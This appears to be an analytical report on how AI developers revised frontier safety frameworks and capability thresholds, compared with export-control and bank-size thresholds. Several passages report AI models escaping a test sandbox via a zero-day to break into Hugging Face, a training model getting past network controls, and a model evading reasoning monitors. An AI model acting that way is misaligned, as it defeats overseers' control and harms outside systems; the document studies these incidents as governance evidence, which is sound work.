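Version 3.0 made a more important change to this level. The previous version covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, but the new one covers only a model that "has been used" this way. A model that could double the pace of research no longer reaches the level until people have used it to do so. Google DeepMind still sets alert thresholds that are triggered as a model nears a level, so it might act sooner, but the definition is looser. It is also harder to apply because version 3.0 gives no figure for the acceleration.

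### From "on hold" to comparison with others

Google DeepMind also weakened its commitments for when safeguards are not ready. Under version 1.0, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or use additional protocols such as more precise tests. Either response had to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security or was on the market without appropriate safeguards. Under version 2.0, the response "may involve" a hold. Version 3.0 drops that sentence. It requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, and it allows further development if Google DeepMind judges the security of the model's weights adequate.

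The testing schedule also became less specific. The first version aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, while the second committed only to regular testing. Version 3.0 required an assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment and another if a later version was materially more capable. It was stricter in one respect, requiring approval for a model that reached an AI research capability level before large-scale use inside Google as well as before release.

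Google DeepMind began tying its safeguards to other developers' conduct in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended a security level for each capability level, but addressed the recommendation to the whole industry and wrote that it would be "of limited social utility" if others did not follow it. A year later, Anthropic similarly separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

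In version 2.0, Google DeepMind allowed itself to adjust these security levels if, for example, its model was no more capable than widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 replaced that condition with a comparison to publicly available models "that have weaker security applied". Google DeepMind can now cite a rival's poorly protected model as a reason to lower its own security even if someone has used that model to carry out an attack, which version 2.0 did not allow.

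Google DeepMind similarly considers the added risk from releasing a model likely to be low if other models are equally capable and have few safeguards. Unlike OpenAI when it formally invokes its clause about rivals, Google DeepMind does not have to announce that it has relied on such a comparison, and its security only has to match that of other developers.

### Google DeepMind's version 3.1

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) tightened several rules. It introduced two Tracked Capability Levels for "significant but not severe" harm, with lighter but still compulsory risk assessments. One covers weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google DeepMind cannot rule out them significantly undermining human control. This second level is defined almost identically to the first control level in version 3.0, which had no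 release conditions. Models that reach the new level need periodic assessments, including of risky uses inside Google, and further safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

Google DeepMind removed the second control level, for models that can undermine control even while monitored, without replacing it. Such a model would still meet the definition of the new tracked level, but there is no longer a separate threshold for the point at which monitoring fails. The change log lists the merger of misalignment and AI research into one category, but leaves out the removal of this level. It also leaves out that Google DeepMind now promises to review the framework every year, whereas it previously promised to update it.

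Google DeepMind raised its recommended security for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation risks from RAND's second level to a new "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The measures may include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Google DeepMind kept the provisions about other developers' models.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the revision a meaningful improvement, mainly because of the tracked levels and stronger security. The reviewer objects that Google DeepMind does not explain how "significant" harm from weapons differs from "severe" harm, or say who can block a release or when outside experts must be involved. The first objection matters most for future revisions, because evaluators could move a model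 from one level to the other without any change in the framework's text.

### Meta's new headings

Meta published its first framework in February 2025 and its second on 8 April 2026, together with a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark. The headings in the second framework's table of thresholds suggest a large retreat from the first.

| Part | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
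|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Main test | Would the model "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario? | Could it "substantially contribute" to one? |
| Access to a critical-risk model | A small number of experts | Heightened access controls |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
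| Baseline for comparison | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |

The rules under the headings changed less. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) already allowed Meta to release a high-risk model after reducing its risk to moderate. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* keeps this rule and adds that Meta must validate the safeguards. For a critical-risk model, the earlier framework barred further development until Meta had identified adequate safeguards, while the newer one requires Meta to have implemented and validated them. This wording is stricter, but the newer framework's table also uses the vaguer condition that risks be "within acceptable levels".

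The new main test is stricter, because a model can contribute substantially to an attack without being the only thing that makes it possible. The access rule is looser. The baseline is a clarification that prevents drift, much like OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind similarly compares its models with a world without generative AI.

Meta also removed an unusual procedure from the critical row. Under that procedure, if a model appeared to enable a catastrophic scenario, Meta would pause and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new scenarios to the framework and reassess the model against them. The procedure had a sound purpose, since a person who can complete one part of an attack can't necessarily complete the rest. But it also meant Meta could revise its highest threshold after a model had reached it.

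Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous", citing its wider range of risks, stronger deployment decisions and new public safety reports. It does not explain why Meta abandoned the headings requiring it to stop or to withhold release.

### xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI promised an update within three months but took six. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, the biggest change in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) was the removal of the draft's evaluation thresholds.

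The adopted version did have numerical conditions for release, but these measured a model's behaviour rather than its dangerous abilities. xAI would accept a model that was dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK and answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. The LessWrong version of the post calls these conditions "near-meaningless". It also quotes xAI's argument that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1 raised no serious concern because people would mainly use the model for coding, although the rule made no exception for coding models.

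xAI's later changes tracked new legal requirements. It renamed its policy on 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect, and its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with that law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) uses the risk categories in the EU's code of practice and is dated 30 June, about a month before the European Commission's enforcement powers began.

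Microsoft's first framework, published in February 2025, covered weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds capability thresholds for loss of control and harmful manipulation. Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in 2025, and no later version is known.

### Whether the changes point one way

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' published safety policies, including their capability thresholds, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The edition that covers version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy also lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's and xAI's August 2025 policy, so it describes the industry in late 2025. The survey can show that the policies have similar components, but not whether companies follow them or have made them stricter over time.

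*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the companies' published frameworks on elements of risk management. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because thresholds relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The scores are based on published texts at a single date, so they do not show whether the frameworks became weaker or what the companies do internally.

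In successive versions of their safety policies, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all expanded the risks they cover, and Google DeepMind raised its security standard. However, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both weakened their commitments to pause. Some changes can't be classified as stricter or looser because of the vague wording identified in the scoring study. For example, Google DeepMind replaced a tenfold cost reduction with "sufficient uplift" in its cyber threshold, which may have made the threshold easier or harder to reach.

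Some companies may never have revised their frameworks. METR lists policies from Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Amazon and NVIDIA without version numbers. This is weak evidence, because Microsoft's entry had no version number either, and Microsoft later issued a new version. Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories are missing from METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Unless they published policies that METR did not count, they had missed the February 2025 deadline by more than seven months.

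## Do thresholds move when models come close to them?

Anthropic has often revised its policy shortly before a launch, and several of those revisions changed rules that would soon apply to its next model. OpenAI replaced its framework the day before it released o3, but the new rules made little difference to that model. Both companies have also treated models as dangerous without proof that they were, and OpenAI has delayed work as a result. Anthropic's largest relaxation, version 3.0, came six weeks before its next major launch and eight and a half months before the company decided that it had met its AI research threshold.

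### Revisions, launches and findings

If developers revise a threshold so they can release a model, the revision should come shortly before the release. It should also change the threshold the model is near, or the consequence of crossing it.

| Revision | Nearest launch or finding | Gap | Did it affect what the model was near? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October | 7 days before | Unclear. It relaxed the self-replication trigger |
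| Anthropic 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May | 52 days before | No. Opus 4 was near the threshold for helping novices make weapons |
| OpenAI framework, 15 April 2025 | o3, 16 April | 1 day before | Slightly |
| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Opus 4 and first use of ASL-3, 22 May | 8 days before | Yes. It narrowed the security Opus 4 needed |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Statement on Opus 4.6, 10 February | 14 days after | Yes. It removed the threshold in question |
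| Anthropic 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | 5 days before | Yes, but with mixed effect |
| Anthropic 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, 9 June | 41 days before | No. It concerned outside review |
| Anthropic 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Finding on Mythos 5, 9 June | 14 days before | Yes, with mixed effect |
| Anthropic 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Cut-off date for Anthropic's August Risk Report, 15 July | 7 days before | Yes. It made the AI research threshold harder to reach |

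### Could the timing be coincidence?

If a company launches a model every eight weeks, a revision made on a random date has a one in four chance of falling in the two weeks before a launch and looking suspicious.

Anthropic's main launches were further apart than that. Between 20 June 2024 and 9 June 2026 it released ten leading models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its October upgrade, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. That makes nine intervals in 719 days, or about 80 days each. The chance that a random date falls in the two weeks before one of these launches is

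9 × 14 ÷ 719 ≈ 17.5 per cent.

Anthropic made seven revisions in that period, from version 2.0 to version 3.3, so we would expect about one to fall in such a window by chance. Four did (versions 2.0, 2.2, 3.1 and 3.3). If the revision dates were random and independent, four or more would fall in such windows about 2 per cent of the time. Counting smaller models as launches brings the spacing between launches close to eight weeks and raises that probability to about 7 per cent.

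The timing is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence. However, seven revisions are a small sample, three of the four hits came within 13 months, and a different window would change the result. OpenAI's single revision is even less likely to be a coincidence. It released five main models between o1 on 5 December 2024 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about 61 days apart, so a random date would fall on the day before a launch less than 2 per cent of the time. OpenAI clearly planned the revision and the o3 launch together, since it assessed o3 under the new framework.

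Such planning has an innocent explanation. A company that has spent months rewriting its policy has good reason to finish before the next launch, to avoid assessing the model under rules it is about to discard. The timing test also picks out the wrong cases. It flags version 3.1, which made the AI research threshold easier to reach in some circumstances, but not version 3.0, which removed the commitment to pause. Checking whether a revision changed the outcome for a particular model gives better evidence than counting the days between the revision and the model's launch.

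### What the revisions changed for particular models

The clearest case is version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which excluded some insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard has to guard against. Anthropic applied that standard for the first time eight days after the revision took effect. Whether its security at the time would have met the earlier wording is not public. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision", but it had an incentive to settle the standard's scope before having to meet it.

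The part of OpenAI's biology threshold most relevant to o3 hardly changed. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Both the old and new frameworks rated that ability High, and OpenAI judged o3 to be below that level. The company no longer had to score o3 for persuasion, but nothing suggests that o3 would have exceeded the old persuasion limit.

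Version 3.0 had a larger effect, though not mainly on Opus 4.6. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to establish. Crossing the threshold would have changed little, because Anthropic already applied ASL-3 security to its strongest models and was writing something close to the case on misaligned goals that the threshold would require.

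SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it knew when it released Opus 4.5 that later models would be close to the AI R&D-4 threshold, so it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for each of them. It published the report for Opus 4.6 with the February statement. Removing AI R&D-4 two weeks later therefore saved the company little work. Removing the duties attached to AI R&D-5, the threshold for dramatically faster progress, saved it far more work because they included security against hostile states.

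Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. gentic.news reports that the company judged the model to have crossed its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons but not its threshold for novel weapons, which it had redefined in version 3.3 two weeks earlier. In the system card, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic writes that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That resembles the old definition's "significantly help threat actors", but the old definition also required weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, and Anthropic does not say there that Mythos 5 could help with those. The model might have crossed the old threshold, but the evidence doesn't establish this.

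The finding made little practical difference, because Anthropic applied protections for both thresholds. Anthropic also described the changes openly in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which has separate sections on the revised weapons and AI research thresholds. But the changes make it harder to use the finding to judge how dangerous models have become, because "not crossed" in June did not mean what it would have meant in early May.

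### A threshold met by expectation

The AI research threshold is the one whose wording came closest to determining whether it had been met. It requires the pace of AI progress to double. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added a second baseline for measuring that doubling, which is the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. The change took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August report.

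In that report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed the relevant section with access to the unredacted version and, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), calculated that the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it "plausible" that the models had already crossed what it calls an early warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

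With a figure of 1.97, the choice of baseline could easily decide the result. The published figures do not show whether Anthropic would have crossed the threshold under version 3.1, so it is unclear whether the July revision changed the finding.

Either way, Anthropic soon said it had met the harder threshold. Zinner traces the change through three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share sale. On 26 October, the company wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

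A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count expected doublings as well as observed ones. This precaution is sensible because benchmark scores show a speed-up only after the research behind it has been done. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously recognised an acceleration only in hindsight.

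But outsiders cannot check forecasts they haven't seen, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

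Version 3.0 made the most difference here, because crossing the threshold no longer committed Anthropic to security against hostile states. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". The definitions are not identical, and outsiders cannot tell whether the same forecast would have triggered the old rule. Still, Anthropic weakened the consequences in February and, by its own account, reached a similar threshold in November. That gap is far too long for a two-week test to detect.

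That month, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the start of the main training run for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the extra time was for protecting model weights and improving alignment, and that more than 100 additional employees would move to safety work. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay and described it as a voluntary step towards a higher standard.

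### Disputes over what the words required

A company can also avoid a threshold's consequences by reading the text narrowly. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks. Critics argued that this rating required OpenAI to put safeguards against misalignment in place before using the model heavily inside the company, and that it had not done so.

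OpenAI denied breaking its rules. It said the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, Fortune).

That reading is possible, since the passage is ambiguous, as Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out when the framework appeared. But it makes the safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, which was only a research category and had no threshold. It also reverses the burden of proof, since OpenAI rated the model High for cyberattacks as a precaution, without requiring proof of the ability, but withheld a safeguard because the model had not shown autonomy.

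The argument returned in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They used a previously unknown software flaw, a "zero-day", to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face. Several AI safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold, which should have halted their development.

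A model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a hardened target when given only a general goal. The July attack is weak evidence of the first ability, because a few successful exploits don't establish an ability across many systems. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that thought a plain reading made the models Critical, accepted that "of all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the ones the models used. The attack fits the second description better, though people can disagree about whether the strategy was new or the targets hardened.

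OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI later named Astra as its first Critical model, which implied that the unreleased model from July had not been rated Critical either. Critics had asked OpenAI to explain why the attack fell short of the second test, but it gave no detailed account.

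The critics' case on the misalignment safeguards became somewhat stronger. The models had reportedly operated alone for days, so a lack of long-range autonomy was no longer a plausible excuse. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools. It also found, in retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the attack, but it had not applied them where the models escaped.

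### When developers treated a threshold as crossed

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had not concluded that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but its policy required the protections because it could no longer rule that out. Seven months earlier, it had published an outline of the planned safeguards, which included filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, slower checks on past conversations and a procedure for closing newly discovered jailbreaks. A capability threshold is meant to get safeguards prepared before a model needs them, and this one did, even though Anthropic had just narrowed the accompanying security standard.

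A threshold can stay in place while the protections it triggers have serious gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months after Anthropic introduced them. Anthropic itself disclosed the lapse in its August Risk Report.

OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as High for biology although it had no definitive proof that a novice could use it to cause severe harm. A month earlier, it had described the safeguards it was preparing. Any relaxation in the April revision of its framework did not stop OpenAI from treating a system as High three months later.

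Astra was a harder test because the rating was higher and OpenAI gave up more by delaying. On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. It announced this the next day and paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

More evidence followed in August. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. While taking that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September.

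OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it would rewrite the framework. It could have waited for new definitions, but it applied the existing ones to its flagship model. This is good evidence that OpenAI does not always move a threshold when a model gets close.

OpenAI slowed or stopped work several times that year, and only some of the pauses followed from a threshold:

| Work affected | Duration | Main reason |
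|---|---|---|
| Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet | From July, lifted case by case | Hugging Face incident |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face incident |
| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August, lifted case by case | Possible Critical rating |
| Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Hugging Face incident and possible Critical rating |
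| Training and testing of the most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | A model in training got past network controls |

The last figure comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November safety post. In that post, OpenAI also cited its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of waiting until a model meets the company's standards.

For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development only until it has specified adequate safeguards, so writing them down could be enough to end the halt. OpenAI was stricter than the framework requires in one way, keeping work paused until each project met the new security rules. But it never stopped all development of Astra, and some training continued under those rules.

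OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard Stein-Perlman had criticised as vague. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 56 per cent of tests.

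However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Monitoring that reasoning was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on to release the model. Because of the threshold, OpenAI added protections and accepted a delay of several weeks, but the company alone decided when those protections were good enough.

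## What makes some thresholds easier to move than others?

A threshold can move quickly when few people have to agree and nobody outside can delay them. Trump ended the US reporting thresholds with one signature, and Anthropic can rewrite its policy with its board's approval. The European Commission can change the EU's 10^25 FLOP value without new legislation, but Parliament or the member states can block the change. Whether anyone tries to move a threshold depends on what burdens come with crossing it and who bears them.

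The table also includes two older American thresholds with longer records. One limited exports of fast computers, and the other sets the size at which a bank faces stricter supervision.

| Threshold | Legal form | Who can change it | Steps and notice | Cost of crossing | Who gains if it is relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting, 10^26 | Executive order | President; Commerce could adjust the value | Signature, no notice | Confidential reports | The largest developers, slightly |
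| US control on model weights, 10^26 | Export regulation | BIS | Announcement to stop enforcement; published rule to repeal | Export licence | Developers of large closed models |
| SB 53, 10^26 | State statute | California's legislature and governor | New act | Published framework, incident reports | Developers above the threshold |
| EU presumption, 10^25 | Statute with a delegated power | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Three months for objections, extendable by three | Evaluation, risk mitigation, security, incident reports | Developers just above the threshold |
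| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Company policy | Board, after consulting the Trust | Publication by the effective date, with a list of changes | Safeguards and, until 2026, a pause | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Company policy written to meet legal duties | OpenAI | Changes and reasons published within 30 days | Further safeguards or no deployment | OpenAI |
| Computer exports | Regulation, with a procedure set by statute | President | Report to Congress, then a wait of 180 days, later 60 | Government review of each sale | Computer makers |
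| Bank size | Number in a statute | Congress | New act | Stress tests, stricter capital and liquidity rules | Banks between the old and new values |

### Who has to agree

A new president can withdraw a predecessor's executive order without a vote, a notice period or a stated reason, so the thresholds in Executive Order 14110 could end in a day. A regulation lasts longer, at least formally. BIS stopped enforcing the 10^26 control on model weights in May 2025 but had still not repealed it in the spring of 2026.

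No outsider, including a regulator, can veto or delay a new version of a company's policy. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in under three years.

To change the EU value, the Commission has to consult experts from the member states and adopt a delegated act. Under the EU treaties, Parliament can block the act only with a majority of all its members, including those who don't vote, and the Council, which represents the governments, only with a qualified majority. France and Germany could therefore get a higher threshold without winning a vote, as long as the Commission adopted one and neither Parliament nor the Council objected.

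The threshold has stayed at 10^25 because the Commission, the only body that can start the process of changing it, has not done so. Parliament and the Council have therefore had no act to reject so far. The Commission may expect objections, but there is no public evidence of that.

The same arrangement can keep an outdated threshold in place. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code of practice's safety chapter warned in 2025 that the 10^25 threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models. Their statement, reproduced with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They had written the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it.

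They suggested a higher threshold, a quick way to contest the presumption, and enforcement priorities, published by the Commission, stating that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most capable models. The priorities would narrow the rule without a delegated act, so Parliament and the Council would have no formal chance to object. When a threshold is hard to change, officials have more reason to adjust the rules around it, and outsiders are less likely to notice those adjustments than a change to the threshold itself.

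How much anyone gains by moving a threshold depends partly on the burden of crossing it. The US reporting duty was light, so companies gained little from its repeal. Anthropic's pause commitment could have made the company lose its place among the leading developers, and Anthropic controlled the text. As Williams and Freund describe, Anthropic also had a reason to keep the commitment, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly regulatory intervention. But a company can avoid much of that reaction by changing the text before the commitment applies.

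### The limit on fast computers

In January 1996 the United States sorted other countries into four tiers for computer exports. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Companies needed a licence to sell machines above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to military buyers in these countries, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers. After American computers turned up at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, Congress intervened.

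The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 required exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If one of the reviewing agencies objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise this threshold, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to address whether comparable machines were available from other countries, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect American security.

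| Announced | Notification limit for third-tier countries (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| November 1997 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold in just over four years, doubling on average every seven or eight months. Congress could not block an increase without passing a law, so the waiting period only delayed changes. Congress cut that period to 60 days in 2000, after computer makers complained that ordinary business machines were passing the limit faster than the government could raise it.

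Requiring the president to give reasons did not stop the increases either. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the president's report on the latest increase did not fully address what the law required. The new limit had already taken effect, and it remained in force.

In April 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. MTOPS no longer distinguished purpose-built supercomputers well from machines assembled out of many ordinary processors. The new measure multiplies each processor's peak speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, a type suited to scientific calculation, and by 0.3 if it is not, and adds the results. The limit became 0.75 trillion weighted FLOP per second. A machine with a peak speed of 2 trillion FLOP per second would score 0.6 with non-vector processors, below the limit, and 1.8 with vector processors,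 above it.

### The bank-size threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress wrote this threshold into the statute and did not link it to inflation or the growth of the banking system. The Federal Reserve could raise it for some requirements if a council of regulators recommended this, but not for the main rules on capital, liquidity and stress tests.

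The threshold lasted eight years, until Trump signed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act on 24 May 2018, which raised it to $250 billion. The Act exempted banks with less than $100 billion in assets immediately and those with between $100 billion and $250 billion 18 months later. But the Federal Reserve kept the power to apply the stricter standards to banks in that range if it saw a risk to financial stability or to the banks' own soundness.

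Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, failed in March 2023. In its review the following month, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and its own supervisors, who had not acted forcefully enough. It also found that the looser rules adopted after the 2018 act and a less assertive approach to supervision had impeded effective oversight. The higher threshold was therefore one of several contributing causes.

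### What carries over to AI

The older computer and bank thresholds both rose in large steps after growth had brought in more machines or banks than they were meant to cover. The EU threshold is in a similar position. The computer case suggests that requiring a notice period and stated reasons for a change won't keep a threshold in place once an industry outgrows it. Setting the bank threshold in statute kept it in place longer, but Congress then raised it fivefold in one step.

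The bank case also shows the risk of relying on discretion. Silicon Valley Bank was in the range where officials could still have applied stricter standards. If the Commission raised the EU threshold, it would similarly depend on designating individual models, a power it has not visibly used.

Other features of bank and computer thresholds don't carry over to AI. Inflation and growth make a fixed bank threshold stricter over time, but a fixed compute threshold also becomes laxer in one respect, because better training methods let capable models stay below it. Foreign availability is a good reason to stop requiring export licenses for a computer that the buyer can get elsewhere. The same argument applies to exporting model weights, but it is a much weaker reason to stop testing a model for danger. AI developers also write their own capability thresholds, whereas computer makers and banks only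 lobbied over theirs.

### Rules for revising a framework

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has required large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define that phrase. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about following their frameworks, and only the attorney general can sue over violations.

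SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework, release a model under the new version and explain the change afterwards. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it to a model in May 2025. If SB 53 had been in force then, the company could have waited until 22 days after the model's launch to publish its reasons.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must do more. For every update to their framework, they must add a changelog describing how and why it changed, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the new version. They also have to assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it inadequate. A serious incident or near miss can be such a reason, even if it involved another company's similar model. In the assessment, the company must look 12 months ahead and list any cases in which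 it failed to follow its own framework.

The code also limits what a revised framework can contain. The framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art". This standard is vague, but a regulator could use it against a company that falls behind its peers. For the main systemic risks, a company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. Anthropic had made a similar promise, to define each level before reaching the one below, but dropped it in March 2025.

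The code requires tiers for harmful manipulation, among other risks, but OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has none for it. This appears to fall short of the code, though the document is a public summary and the full version that goes to the AI Office may contain more.

OpenAI describes its own revision procedure in the same document. The Safety Advisory Group, several senior safety, security and legal officers, or the company's executives can propose a change. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are needed. OpenAI presents material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". The section's title mentions approval, but its text does not say that either body must approve changes or can reject them. OpenAI promises to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days, the same deadline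 as California's, and to reassess the framework at least once a year.

These rules apply to whichever document a company uses as its legal framework, which leaves a gap. OpenAI uses its governance framework, while Anthropic says it meets such requirements through documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A company could therefore weaken its better-known voluntary policy, leave the legal document unchanged, and argue that it had no duty to justify the change. A regulator could reply that the two documents belong together, and OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices.

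### Whether anyone has tested these rules

No court or regulator is publicly known to have ruled on a revision under SB 53 or the EU code. The closest case was a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report it released with the model.

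OpenAI's answer to the accusation of noncompliance raises the question of whether a safety report can revise a framework. SB 53 gives no test for distinguishing a revision from an explanation of the existing text. A revision may be a material modification that the company has to justify. But if the report counts only as an explanation, a developer can narrow a commitment on launch day by saying it had always meant the narrower version.

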